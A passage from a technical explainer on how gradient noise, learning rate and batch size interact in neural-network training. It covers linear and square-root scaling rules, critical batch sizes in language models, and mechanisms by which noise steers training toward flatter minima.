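If the linear rule held exactly, runs at the same temperature would have the same R, |G|² and tr(Σ). But multiplying both η and B by k multiplies η|G|² by k and leaves T tr(Σ) unchanged, so the rule can hold only while η|G|² is negligible, which requires B to be much smaller than tr(Σ)/|G|². Suppose the noise term is 100 times the gradient term at the original batch size. Doubling both η and B then raises the right-hand side by 1%, but multiplying both by 100 nearly doubles it.

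A network that meets this condition could still depart from the stochastic differential equation in other ways. Shrinking η at a fixed temperature would test this, but the batch must shrink too, and its size cannot go below one. Li, Malladi and Arora instead amplified the noise. They combined the gradients of two batches with weights ½(1 + √(2ℓ − 1)) and ½(1 − √(2ℓ − 1)), where ℓ > 1. For ℓ = 4 the weights are about 1.82 and −0.82. They add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, but their squares add up to 4, so the noise variance is four times as large. Dividing the learning rate by 4 and taking four times as many steps then gives the same temperature with smaller steps. If the training curves stay the same as ℓ grows, the original steps were small enough. Li, Malladi and Arora found that the equation captured the training and test performance of common image classifiers, so ordinary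 learning rates are not necessarily too large for the equation to hold.

### How large a batch is worth using

The ratio tr(Σ)/|G|² also answers a more practical question. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked which learning rate lowers the loss most in a single update. If H is the Hessian, the expected loss after an update is approximately

L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

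The term η|G|² is the gain from moving downhill. The last term is the cost of curvature, partly along the gradient itself and partly along the random directions that the noise adds. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives the best learning rate,

η_best = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

where η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) is the best rate without noise and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG). If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and B_noise becomes tr(Σ)/|G|², the gradient noise scale. The reduction in loss per update has the same form as the learning rate: its maximum divided by 1 + B_noise/B.

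If B_noise stays constant during training, the numbers of updates and examples needed to reach a given loss are as follows, each expressed as a multiple of its minimum.

| Batch size ÷ B_noise | Best learning rate ÷ η_max | Updates needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 11 |

Training with small batches takes fewer examples but more updates than training with large ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of updates. At that batch size, a run needs twice the minimum of each. Their theory implies that the critical batch size roughly equals B_noise.

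*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* tested the noise scale on eight tasks, from classifying handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images for ImageNet to millions of game steps for Dota 2. The noise scale grew during training as the loss fell. Larger models reached higher noise scales, but apparently only because they reached a lower loss.

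When the batch size B is far below the noise scale B_noise, the best learning rate is nearly proportional to B, in agreement with the linear rule. It levels off for larger batches. The temperature at the best learning rate is η_max/(B + B_noise), which is almost constant for small batches and falls once B approaches B_noise.

The gradient noise scale is a batch size, not a temperature, and one can measure it at fixed weights without choosing a learning rate. The training settings still affect it by changing where the weights are. For one weight fluctuating around a minimum, the average squared gradient is h²v, so the noise scale is σ²/(h²v), or (2 − ηh)/(ηh) times the batch size. When ηh = 0.1, the noise scale is 19 times the batch size, and the linear rule works well. When ηh = 1.6, it is only a quarter of the batch size. In this simple case, requiring noise to dominate the gradient is the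 same as requiring steps to be small.

### A limit that grows with the training set

The noise scale concerns how fast training progresses. *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (Sclocchi and Wyart, 2023) studies when temperature affects the final weights, using a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and takes the sign of the sum. The correct label depends only on the sign of one coordinate, x₁. Training starts with all weights at zero and stops when every example is on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin.

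At small batch sizes and high learning rates, noise dominates and keeps the vector of weights on the irrelevant coordinates at a length proportional to the temperature T. Examples with x₁ closest to zero are the hardest to classify, because even small irrelevant weights can push them to the wrong side of the boundary. If the density of examples near the boundary is proportional to |x₁|^χ, the closest of N examples typically lies at a distance of about N^(−γ), where γ = 1/(1 + χ). The weight on x₁ must grow to about T × N^γ to classify that example correctly. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the length of the final weight vector.

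The first update gives the weights a length of about η. If this exceeds T × N^γ, the first step, not the temperature, determines the final length. Since T = η/B, that happens when B exceeds about N^γ, a threshold Sclocchi and Wyart call B*. If χ = 1, quadrupling the training set doubles B*. If χ = 0, more examples lie near the boundary, the problem is harder, and B* grows in direct proportion to the training set.

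The remaining regime, where the temperature T is well below the margin, is ordinary gradient descent. The weights have to grow anyway to achieve the margin, so the noise is too weak for changes in T to affect the result.

Sclocchi and Wyart found the same three regimes in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and B* again grew as a power of the training-set size. They measured how strongly the outputs aligned with the correct labels, because a deep network has no single weight corresponding to the one on x₁. They kept the learning rate constant from the start. Warmup may raise B*, because it shrinks the early steps that dominate at large batch sizes.

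### Why Adam has a square-root rule

Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of its average squared gradient. For a weight with mean gradient G and single-example variance σ², that average is about G² + σ²/B. When noise dominates, the square root is about σ/√B, so Adam behaves like SGD with an effective learning rate of η√B/σ. Dividing this rate by B gives an effective temperature of η/(σ√B), so η must grow with √B to keep the temperature constant.

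Malladi and colleagues explain the rule by calculating how far the gradient and the noise each move a weight. Over n updates, the gradient moves the weight by about nη√B G/σ, and the noise adds a random displacement with variance nη². If the batch grows fourfold and the number of epochs stays the same, n falls to a quarter. Doubling η then leaves both quantities unchanged.

For very large batches, the gradient is much larger than the noise, so the square root in Adam's denominator is close to the size of G. Adam then moves each weight by about η per update regardless of batch size, and no learning rate gives the same balance of movement and noise as before. Malladi and colleagues show that no stochastic differential equation can approximate Adam in this regime.

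Changing the learning rate alone is not enough, because Adam also keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, controlled by β₁ and β₂ respectively. After each update, a past gradient's contribution shrinks by the factor β, so each average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) updates, or B/(1 − β) examples at batch size B. To keep that number of examples constant when the batch size grows by a factor of k, Malladi and colleagues multiply both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by k. They also divide by √k the small constant ε that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

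When the batch size increases fourfold, the rule lowers β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996 and β₁ from 0.9 to 0.6. A tenfold increase lowers β₁ to zero, so the rule cannot be used for larger increases from that starting value.

Malladi and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 256 to 8,192. Performance differed by at most 3% between the smallest and largest batches. In larger experiments, the gap was at most 1.5% in accuracy for image models and 0.5 in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for language models. When they adapted the noise-amplification test to Adam, the training curves for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 stayed close together up to ℓ = 8. The square-root rule is therefore a good approximation over this range, although with a gap of up to 3%, the networks it produces may still differ somewhat.

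### Keeping the path or lowering the loss

The rule of Malladi and colleagues is meant to keep the whole course of training the same. In *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024) sought only to preserve an upper limit on the final loss in a convex problem. They studied AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Like Malladi and colleagues, they multiply the learning rate by √k, but they also multiply the weight decay by √k, and they multiply 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by √k instead of k. For a fourfold increase in batch size, β₁ = 0.9 becomes 0.8 instead of 0.6.

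Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues see no reason in principle to prefer either version of the rule, though their tests on a language model with 160 million weights suggest that theirs may work better in practice. They also argue that the equation of Malladi and colleagues is reliable mainly near minima, not throughout training. Both groups can be right about their own rules, since the final loss can stay the same while the path to it changes. In one simple example with several basins, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues found that β₁ and β₂ influenced which basin Adam reached but not the final loss inside it.

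The formula of McCandlish and colleagues is instead meant to find the learning rate that lowers the loss fastest at each batch size. Two runs tuned this way can have different temperatures even if they end with the same loss. So if the best learning rate departs from the linear or square-root rule, the rule may still preserve the trajectory. This matters for language models, where most of the evidence comes from comparing losses.

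### Critical batch sizes in language models

The gradient noise scale is less reliable for language models because its derivation assumes SGD and, in its simple form, equal curvature in every direction. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* replaces it with a direct measurement. The researchers started several branches from a training checkpoint, each with a different batch size and a learning rate adjusted by the square-root rule. They trained each branch on another 2 billion tokens and looked for the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

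They did this for OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In both, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the larger model it did not follow the same pattern over time.

These measurements were the basis for the growing-batch run that saved 43% of the updates. That run started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens, multiplying the learning rate by √2 each time. After final annealing, its loss was 2.543, against 2.549 for the run with a constant batch of 1,024. The constant-batch run had a slightly lower loss on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, at 1.000 bits per byte of text against 1.008.

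The run that used a large batch of 4,096 documents throughout had a lower loss than the small-batch run before annealing (2.596 against 2.606) but a higher loss afterwards (2.551 against 2.549), so the timing of such comparisons can change which run looks better.

Many recent language models are trained with a learning rate that is constant for most of training and annealed only at the end. According to the critical-batch formula, a larger batch never needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a more systematic reversal during the constant phase. The formula's claim held at first, but the loss curves then crossed, and larger batches needed fewer tokens.

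Their runs all used the same learning rate, so the ones with small batches were also noisier. Near a minimum, SGD's excess loss from noise is ησ²/(4B), and substituting Adam's effective learning rate gives ησ/(4√B). Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues likewise found that the final loss grows in proportion to σ for Adam but to σ² for SGD. At a fixed learning rate, training with a smaller batch therefore levels off at a higher loss, so reaching a given loss requires a batch above some minimum size. The minimum that Zhou and colleagues fitted to their data rose as the target loss fell. When they then trained a model with batches that grew from 2 million to 6 million tokens, its training loss stayed below that of a run with a constant batch of 4 million.

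### Very small batches and fitted exponents

Small batches are often thought to make language-model training unstable. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trace much of this instability to β₂, the decay rate of Adam's running average of squared gradients. Most researchers leave β₂ at about 0.95 whatever the batch size. At that value, a past gradient's weight in the average halves every 13.5 updates. Those updates cover about 6,900 text sequences at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one, where the average becomes very noisy.

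Marek and colleagues instead keep the half-life constant in tokens. When the batch size changes by a factor of k, they raise β₂ to the power k, so 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of one. When β₂ is near 1, this is almost the same as multiplying 1 − β₂ by k, as Malladi and colleagues do. But Marek and colleagues found that β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, which Malladi and colleagues' rule does not predict.

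In a thorough search with a model of 30 million weights and a fixed number of training tokens, all four optimisers tested did best at the smallest batch sizes, where even SGD without momentum became competitive. With 1.3 billion weights and a batch size of one, it matched an AdamW run that used standard settings and a batch size of 512. This comparison somewhat favours SGD, because the researchers tried four learning rates for SGD and only the standard one for AdamW. When they tuned the learning rate of both in a model with 124 million weights, SGD did slightly worse.

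Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, also found that SGD with momentum could match Adam when batches were small, in models of up to 1 billion weights. With larger batches, SGD did worse than Adam at a fixed number of tokens, but it caught up with enough extra updates. They conclude that SGD's critical batch size for language models is close to one, while Adam can make use of much larger batches. However, they kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that this worsens Adam's performance at small batch sizes, which may explain why SGD beat Adam in some runs.

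Estimates of how the best learning rate grows with batch size vary widely. Marek and colleagues found that it rose only about threefold as the batch size went from 1 to 1,024, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.16. Under the square-root rule, it would have risen 32-fold. Their estimate is probably imprecise, because at a batch size of 1 nearly every learning rate they tried gave almost the same loss.

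*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.56, much closer to a square root. At that exponent, an eightfold increase in batch size multiplies the best learning rate by 3.2, compared with 2.8 under the square-root rule and 8 under the linear rule. The fit uses only four batch sizes, from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, in one model with 208 million weights. The optimiser was MuonH, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant and makes every update a fixed fraction of that size. As with Adam, its step length therefore does not depend on the size of the gradient.

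With a suitable learning rate for each batch size, the lowest losses in that study differed by no more than 0.004. Over this range, a larger learning rate can offset almost all of a larger batch's effect on loss. The same study found that the best learning rate falls by about 20% each time the number of training tokens doubles, so it depends on training length as well as batch size. None of these experiments compared the features or algorithms inside models that reached the same loss with different batch sizes.

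## How does gradient noise push training towards flatter minima?

Two runs can reach the same training loss at minima of very different sharpness, and in many experiments the run with noisier gradients ends at the flatter one. Researchers have proposed that noise carries the weights out of sharp basins, makes sharp minima unstable, or causes a slow drift along a connected set of minima. Taking finite steps on different batches also biases the average path. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, and some depend on η and B individually, not only on the ratio η/B.

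### Large batches and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving. Two were fully connected, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on speech, and four were convolutional, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks fitted nearly all their training data with either batch size, but the large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

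Computing the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around each solution for the highest training loss. The box let each weight w change by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The rise in loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss, was about 1% to 30% for the small-batch solutions and about 200% to 930% for the large-batch ones. For each network, the large-batch figure was 9 to 220 times the small-batch figure. The loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

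Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins. To explore this, they trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from the first few epochs still ended at sharp minima, while those that started from later epochs ended at flatter ones and had better test accuracy.

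On CIFAR-10, the large-batch runs also made only about a twentieth as many updates per epoch as the small-batch runs. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the gap in test accuracy to this shortage of updates, and He and colleagues describe evidence that enough extra updates can close the gap. The shortage might also explain some of the sharpness, because the weights can keep moving after the loss has levelled off.

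Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, varied the learning rate as well. They trained a four-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. Among the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy, those trained with a higher η/B had lower sharpness and a smaller Hessian overall. They also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and batch sizes but the same η/B, and the basins had about the same width.

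They also varied the batch size or learning rate during training. A VGG-11 trained with both held constant ended with a sharpness of 19.5 and a training loss of 0.056. Switching the batch size back and forth between two values gave a sharpness of 9.0 and a loss of 0.057. Switching the learning rate instead gave a sharpness of 11.0 and a loss of 0.054. The losses are nearly equal, which makes the sharpness values easier to compare.

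The Fashion-MNIST result is harder to interpret. Every run lasted 300 epochs, so the runs with the highest ratio also covered the most training time. The network also used batch normalisation, which makes the weights feeding into it scale-invariant. Doubling the length of such a weight vector divides its Hessian by four without changing the function, and noisier steps lengthen the vector more. Some of the measured flattening may therefore be only a change of scale.

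Jastrzębski and colleagues supported their experiments with a calculation that assumes the loss is quadratic and the noise covariance equals the Hessian. The average loss near the minimum is then η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. At a given loss, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, must therefore go with a smaller trace. The calculation doesn't explain why training would move to a flatter minimum, because a higher ratio could also leave the trace unchanged and raise the loss.

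### Escape over barriers

Escape from sharp basins would explain why gradient noise pushes training towards flatter minima only if the noise is stronger in sharp basins. If the noise were equal everywhere, the equilibrium odds between equally deep basins would not depend on temperature. Near a well-fitted minimum, the noise variance is often roughly proportional to the curvature, so a sharp basin is effectively hotter than a flat one.

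The time needed to cross a barrier grows roughly as exp(ΔL/τ), where ΔL is the barrier's height and τ is the temperature in units of loss. For example, a barrier of 0.05 might separate two basins, one with four times the curvature of the other. If τ is 0.005 in the flat basin, it is 0.02 in the sharp one. The exponential factors are then exp(10) for the flat basin and exp(2.5) for the sharp one, so the weights take about 1,800 times as long to leave the flat basin and will spend nearly all their time there.

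Raising the noise fourfold makes both escapes much faster, but the factors, now exp(2.5) and exp(0.625), differ only 6.5-fold. Escape is therefore a better explanation of why noisy training ends in flat basins than of why noisier training ends in flatter ones. More noise helps if the run would otherwise be too short to leave the sharp basin, but with unlimited time it weakens the preference for the flat one.

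In a network that can fit every example perfectly, the weights also have to escape before the noise fades.

### Minima that noise makes unstable

A minimum can also repel SGD even though the noise is zero there. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) illustrates this with one weight, x, and two training examples. Both examples have zero loss at x = 0 and at x = 1. At x = 0, each example's loss has a curvature of 2. At x = 1, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2, so full-batch gradient descent behaves the same near both minima. At a learning rate of 0.7, each full-batch step multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4, so gradient descent converges.

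Near x = 1, SGD with a batch of one multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by either 0.86 or −1.66, depending on which example it draws. One draw of each makes the distance 1.43 times as large, so on average the weight moves away exponentially fast. A run that started 0.00001 from x = 1 settled at x = 0, where both examples multiply the distance from 0 by −0.4.

For one weight, let a be the average curvature of the examples and s its standard deviation, which Wu and colleagues call non-uniformity. If the batch is a small part of the training set, the average squared distance from the minimum does not grow as long as

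(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1.

Expanding the square and dividing by ηa turns this into

ηa + (η/B)s²/a ≤ 2.

The first term depends only on the learning rate and gives the usual limit on sharpness, 2/η. The second term depends on the temperature and on how much the curvature varies between examples. Two runs at the same temperature can therefore have different limits.

The two-weight model shows how this becomes a limit on sharpness. Give it many examples whose inputs x follow a bell curve with variance 1 and whose targets equal their inputs. The loss on one example is ½x²(uv − 1)², and its curvature across the curve of minima is x²(u² + v²). Since x² has mean 1 and variance 2, the condition becomes

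η(1 + 2/B)(u² + v²) ≤ 2.

At η = 0.1, the highest stable sharpness is 20 for very large batches, 16.7 for batches of ten and 6.7 for batches of one. The minimum at u = 4, v = 0.25 has a sharpness of 16.06, which is below the limit for batches of ten but above the limit for batches of one. Non-uniformity is exactly proportional to sharpness here, so limiting either one also limits the other.

Wu and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and non-uniformity in neural networks, though their theory does not require one. They use this correlation to explain why smaller batches lowered both quantities. Their experiments used squared error and mostly 1,000 training examples, because non-uniformity takes a lot of computation to measure. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the Hessian vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, so the quadratic analysis no longer applies.

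They also predicted when SGD would leave a minimum. Full-batch gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, with some mislabelled images added, reached a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. For a network with many weights, a simplified version of the condition limits non-uniformity to about √B/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 10 for a batch of one, 20 for a batch of four and 100 for a batch of 100. As predicted, SGD left the minimum at the two smaller batch sizes and stayed at the largest.

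*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a tighter limit, showing that SGD tends to select minima where the trace of the Hessian is at most 2/η, regardless of the size of the model or training set. Stability under full-batch gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue. At η = 0.1, a minimum with 100 eigenvalues of 15 would be stable without noise, but its trace of 1,500 is far above the SGD limit of 20.

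Training cannot settle at an unstable minimum, but stability does not determine which of the stable minima it reaches. If the network fits its data perfectly at a stable minimum, the gradient noise shrinks to zero and the weights stop changing.

### Drift along a valley of minima

If the noise persists, the weights can keep moving after they reach a minimum, without crossing any barrier. The two-weight model allows an exact calculation. Let r = uv − y be the model's error on a batch whose average label is y. One step replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. Squaring both and subtracting gives

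new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

The first-order terms in η cancel, so the gap between the squared weights, u² − v², changes only through the η²r² term. Every step with a nonzero error r shrinks this gap, as long as η|r| is below √2. On the curve uv = 1, the sharpness equals √((u² − v²)² + 4), so a smaller gap means a flatter minimum.

Suppose the weights are on the curve and training adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to the label each time it uses the example. Averaging over a batch gives r² a mean of about σ²/B, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is 1% per step for a batch of one. A hundredfold reduction then takes about 460 steps, compared with about 4,600 for a batch of ten. Starting from u = 2, v = 0.5, either run would lower the sharpness from 4.25 to almost exactly 2, the lowest value on the curve. The true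 times are somewhat shorter because the noise also moves uv around 1, which adds to r².

If we measure training time as the number of steps times η, the drift rate is ησ²/B. The drift therefore obeys the linear scaling rule. Doubling both η and B halves the number of steps needed for a given amount of drift and leaves the training time unchanged. Halving η alone quadruples the number of steps. Li, Wang and Arora proved more generally that, as the learning rate shrinks, movement along a manifold of minima follows its own stochastic differential equation over a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

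The same drift appears in any valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let h be the curvature across the valley and v the variance of the weights in that direction. The fluctuations raise the average loss by ½hv, so where h changes along the valley, the average gradient has a component towards larger h, and gradient descent moves the weights towards smaller h. With label noise, the per-example gradient noise has variance σ²h, which gives v = ησ²/(B(2 − ηh)). For small steps, the drift is the same as if the loss had an extra term ησ²h/(4B).

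*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a similar result for models with many weights. Under smoothness assumptions, label-noise SGD that starts near a minimum comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B and R is a measure of curvature. As η shrinks, R tends to a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. In the two-weight model the trace is u² + v², so label noise acts like weight decay.

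At larger learning rates, a direction with curvature h contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to R. This is 5% more than h/4 when ηh = 0.2, 39% more when ηh = 1, and more than three times h/4 when ηh = 1.9. At the same η/B, larger steps push training more strongly away from the directions of highest curvature, so η/B alone does not determine the outcome.

Blanc and colleagues had shown that label-noise SGD leaves a minimum unless R is stationary there among solutions with zero loss. According to Damian and colleagues, that proof covered movements too small to affect the model's predictions, but their own experiments show a large effect. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent to a perfect fit with 76% test accuracy. They reached another perfect fit, with 48% test accuracy, by first training the network to memorise random labels. Ordinary SGD would stay at either point,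 because every example's gradient is zero there.

From both points, Damian and colleagues continued training with batches of 256 and flipped labels at random with probability 0.2. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose. The run from the first point matched the test accuracy of SGD from a random start, and the run from the second came within 1% of it. The effect was stronger at higher learning rates. All runs used the same batch size, so they do not test the predicted dependence on B.

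Fresh label noise is unusual in practice. Without it, r is zero on every batch once the model fits the training data perfectly, and the drift stops. Damian and colleagues also show that other kinds of noise need not push training towards the minimum of any fixed function. They construct an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever. Chaudhari and Soatto looked for similar loops in trained networks.

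### A bias in the average path

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached a similar penalty without treating SGD as a random process in continuous time. They considered the usual practice of shuffling the data and using each example once per epoch. Let the m batches of an epoch have losses L̂₁ to L̂ₘ. If the weights stayed still, the batch errors would cancel exactly over the epoch. But each gradient comes after the earlier batches have moved the weights, and this leaves a correction of

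η² Σ Ĥⱼ∇L̂ₖ,

where Ĥⱼ is the Hessian on batch j and the sum covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Averaged over all orders, this is half the sum over all pairs of different batches. A smooth path down the full loss would have half the sum over all pairs, including each batch paired with itself. The difference is −½η² Σ Ĥₖ∇L̂ₖ, which equals −¼η² times the gradient of Σ‖∇L̂ₖ‖². Spread over a training time of mη, it has the same effect as changing the loss to

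L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L̂ₖ‖².

On average, SGD follows a smooth path down a loss that includes a penalty on the size of minibatch gradients. When N is much larger than B, this penalty is approximately (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr(Σ), where tr(Σ) is the total variance of single-example gradients. The second term dominates at small batch sizes, so η/B appears again, this time as the strength of a penalty rather than as a temperature.

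The two-weight model shows that this penalty does not require randomness. If training alternates strictly between two examples with input 1 and labels 1 + σ and 1 − σ, using a batch of one, then every step near uv = 1 has an error of about ±σ. Each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²σ², the same rate as with random labels. In full-batch gradient descent, the two errors cancel at uv = 1, so the weights do not drift.

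Smith and colleagues argue that this result challenges the temperature account. The noise strength in the stochastic differential equation is based on the assumption that every batch is drawn independently. With shuffled data, the random differences between runs after one epoch are of order η², the same order as the bias, so Smith and colleagues expect the variance to matter less than most researchers suppose. They also argue that the equation describes SGD only in the limit of small η, where the temperature also goes to zero.

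One experiment tested the idea by taking n small steps of size η/n on each batch before drawing the next. To first order in η, these steps together have the same temperature as one step of size η, but the penalty is n times weaker. The experiment trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 for 400 epochs, tuning the step size for each n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, even though training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. Larger n still did worse when the number of epochs was also tuned.

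This is good evidence that η/B alone does not determine the result, but weaker evidence against the stochastic differential equation. In the two-weight model with label noise, the equation predicts that the imbalance decays at a rate of ησ²/B, which matches SGD with small steps. Taking n steps on the same batch slows this decay by a factor of n, because each step shrinks the imbalance by only η²r²/n². The noise-amplification test of Li, Malladi and Arora also uses smaller steps, but it adds fresh, stronger noise at each step, which leaves the decay unchanged. Their finding that performance stayed the same is therefore compatible with the result of Smith and colleagues.

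Smith and colleagues also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, which raised test accuracy at a learning rate of 1/512, where the built-in penalty is weak. The best coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. This suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the effect of a larger learning rate in this network.

The derivation requires mη, or ηN/B, to be small, because it ignores terms of order (mη)³. For 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. Their experiments suggest that the penalty can usefully describe training even when mη is outside the range the derivation assumes, but the experiments don't show that the ignored terms are small.

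### When less gradient noise means a sharper minimum

Penalizing gradient variance does not always penalize sharpness. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two penalties in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. They assume that SGD ends at the minimum with the smallest average squared batch gradient, and calculate that minimum's sharpness exactly, measured by the trace of the Hessian.

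One extra output is enough to show the effect in the two-weight model. Keep the output uv with target 1 and add a second output, uw, with target 0. Every minimum then has uv = 1 and w = 0, and the trace of the Hessian is v² + 2u². The flattest minimum has u² ≈ 0.71 and a trace of 2.83. If the labels of the two outputs have noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², the gradient variance at a minimum is

σ₁²v² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)u².

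With equal variances, the gradient noise is proportional to the trace, so the minimum with the least noise is also the flattest. With σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 99, the noise is v² + 100u², which is smallest at u² = 0.1 and v² = 10. The trace there is 10.2, more than three times its lowest possible value. Shrinking u reduces the noise that reaches w, but v has to grow to keep uv = 1.

Making the noise more uneven can make the selected minimum arbitrarily sharp. Xu and colleagues found the same trend in four kinds of network, including transformers, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The trace of the Hessian at the end of training rose as the label noise became more uneven across outputs. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. Whether gradient noise leads to flatter minima therefore depends on the data. It does when the steep directions are also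 the noisy ones, which seems to be common but is not guaranteed.

### Selection early in training

Drift and the modified loss describe gradual changes, whereas escape is a jump from one basin to another. These jumps are most likely early in training, when the barriers between basins are low. *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this early timing to explain why more noise leads to flatter minima, even though it weakens the preference for them at a fixed barrier height.

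Their model has two coordinates, one for progress downhill and one for position across the landscape. As training proceeds, a single valley splits into two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other by a constant factor γ, and the barrier between them grows. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the sharper valley is noisier. Both valleys stay stable, which rules out the mechanism of Wu and colleagues.

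Early on, the weights jump freely between the two valleys. As the barrier between them grows, jumps become rare and eventually stop, leaving the weights in one valley. Yang and colleagues call this freezing. Stronger noise delays freezing until the barrier is higher, which favours the flatter valley. Stronger noise also directly weakens the preference for that valley, but in their approximation the delay has the larger effect. The odds of ending in the flatter valley then grow as the noise strength to the power (γ − 1)/2, where γ is how many times flatter it is than the other. Quadrupling η/B therefore doubles the odds if the valley is twice as flat, and quadruples them if it is three times as flat. Simulations with half the runs starting on each side showed the same trend.

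To look for this in a real network, Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected classifier on 1,000 images of digits. They used learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 1,000 (the full batch), and ran each setting 20 times from the same initial weights. They measured how similar two networks were by the overlap between the test images each network got wrong. Networks with an overlap of 0.95 had almost no barrier on the straight line between their weights, while a pair with an overlap of 0.625 had a substantial one. So the valleys differ in the function the network computes, unlike the minima of the two-weight model.

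Noisier settings took longer to reach a training loss of 0.1, produced more varied networks and led to flatter minima. The comparison across all settings uses each setting's maximum flatness, which is likely to be higher when the runs vary more, even if the average is the same. The full distributions at a learning rate of 0.05 are better evidence, and they also show flatter minima for smaller batches.

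Yang and colleagues then tried switching to larger batches partway through training, as Keskar and colleagues had. From many points along one run with η = 0.05 and B = 50, they continued training with full-batch gradient descent. Branches started after about 20 updates ended in sharp valleys with high test loss, while later branches ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Nearly all branches started after the training loss had fallen below 0.1 ended at networks that made the same mistakes, so the valley was already determined by then.

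This experiment provides better evidence of when the selection happens than of what causes it. Barriers between the final networks appeared early in training, but there may have been little barrier to cross when the first branches split off. Noise could have steered the weights towards a flatter valley before the valleys separated, instead of carrying them over a barrier afterwards. The main tests used a small network and an easy task, and an additional test used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

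## What does the learning rate select when there is no noise?

Full-batch gradient descent has no sampling noise, so it has no equivalent of a temperature. The learning rate still affects which solution training reaches, because gradient descent cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply for its step size. In neural networks, this limit on curvature affects most of training. Small batches lower the limit by an amount that depends on the learning rate η and batch size B, but not just on their ratio η/B.

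### The 2/η limit

For one weight w with loss ½hw² and curvature h, the gradient is hw, so an update without noise multiplies w by

1 − ηh.

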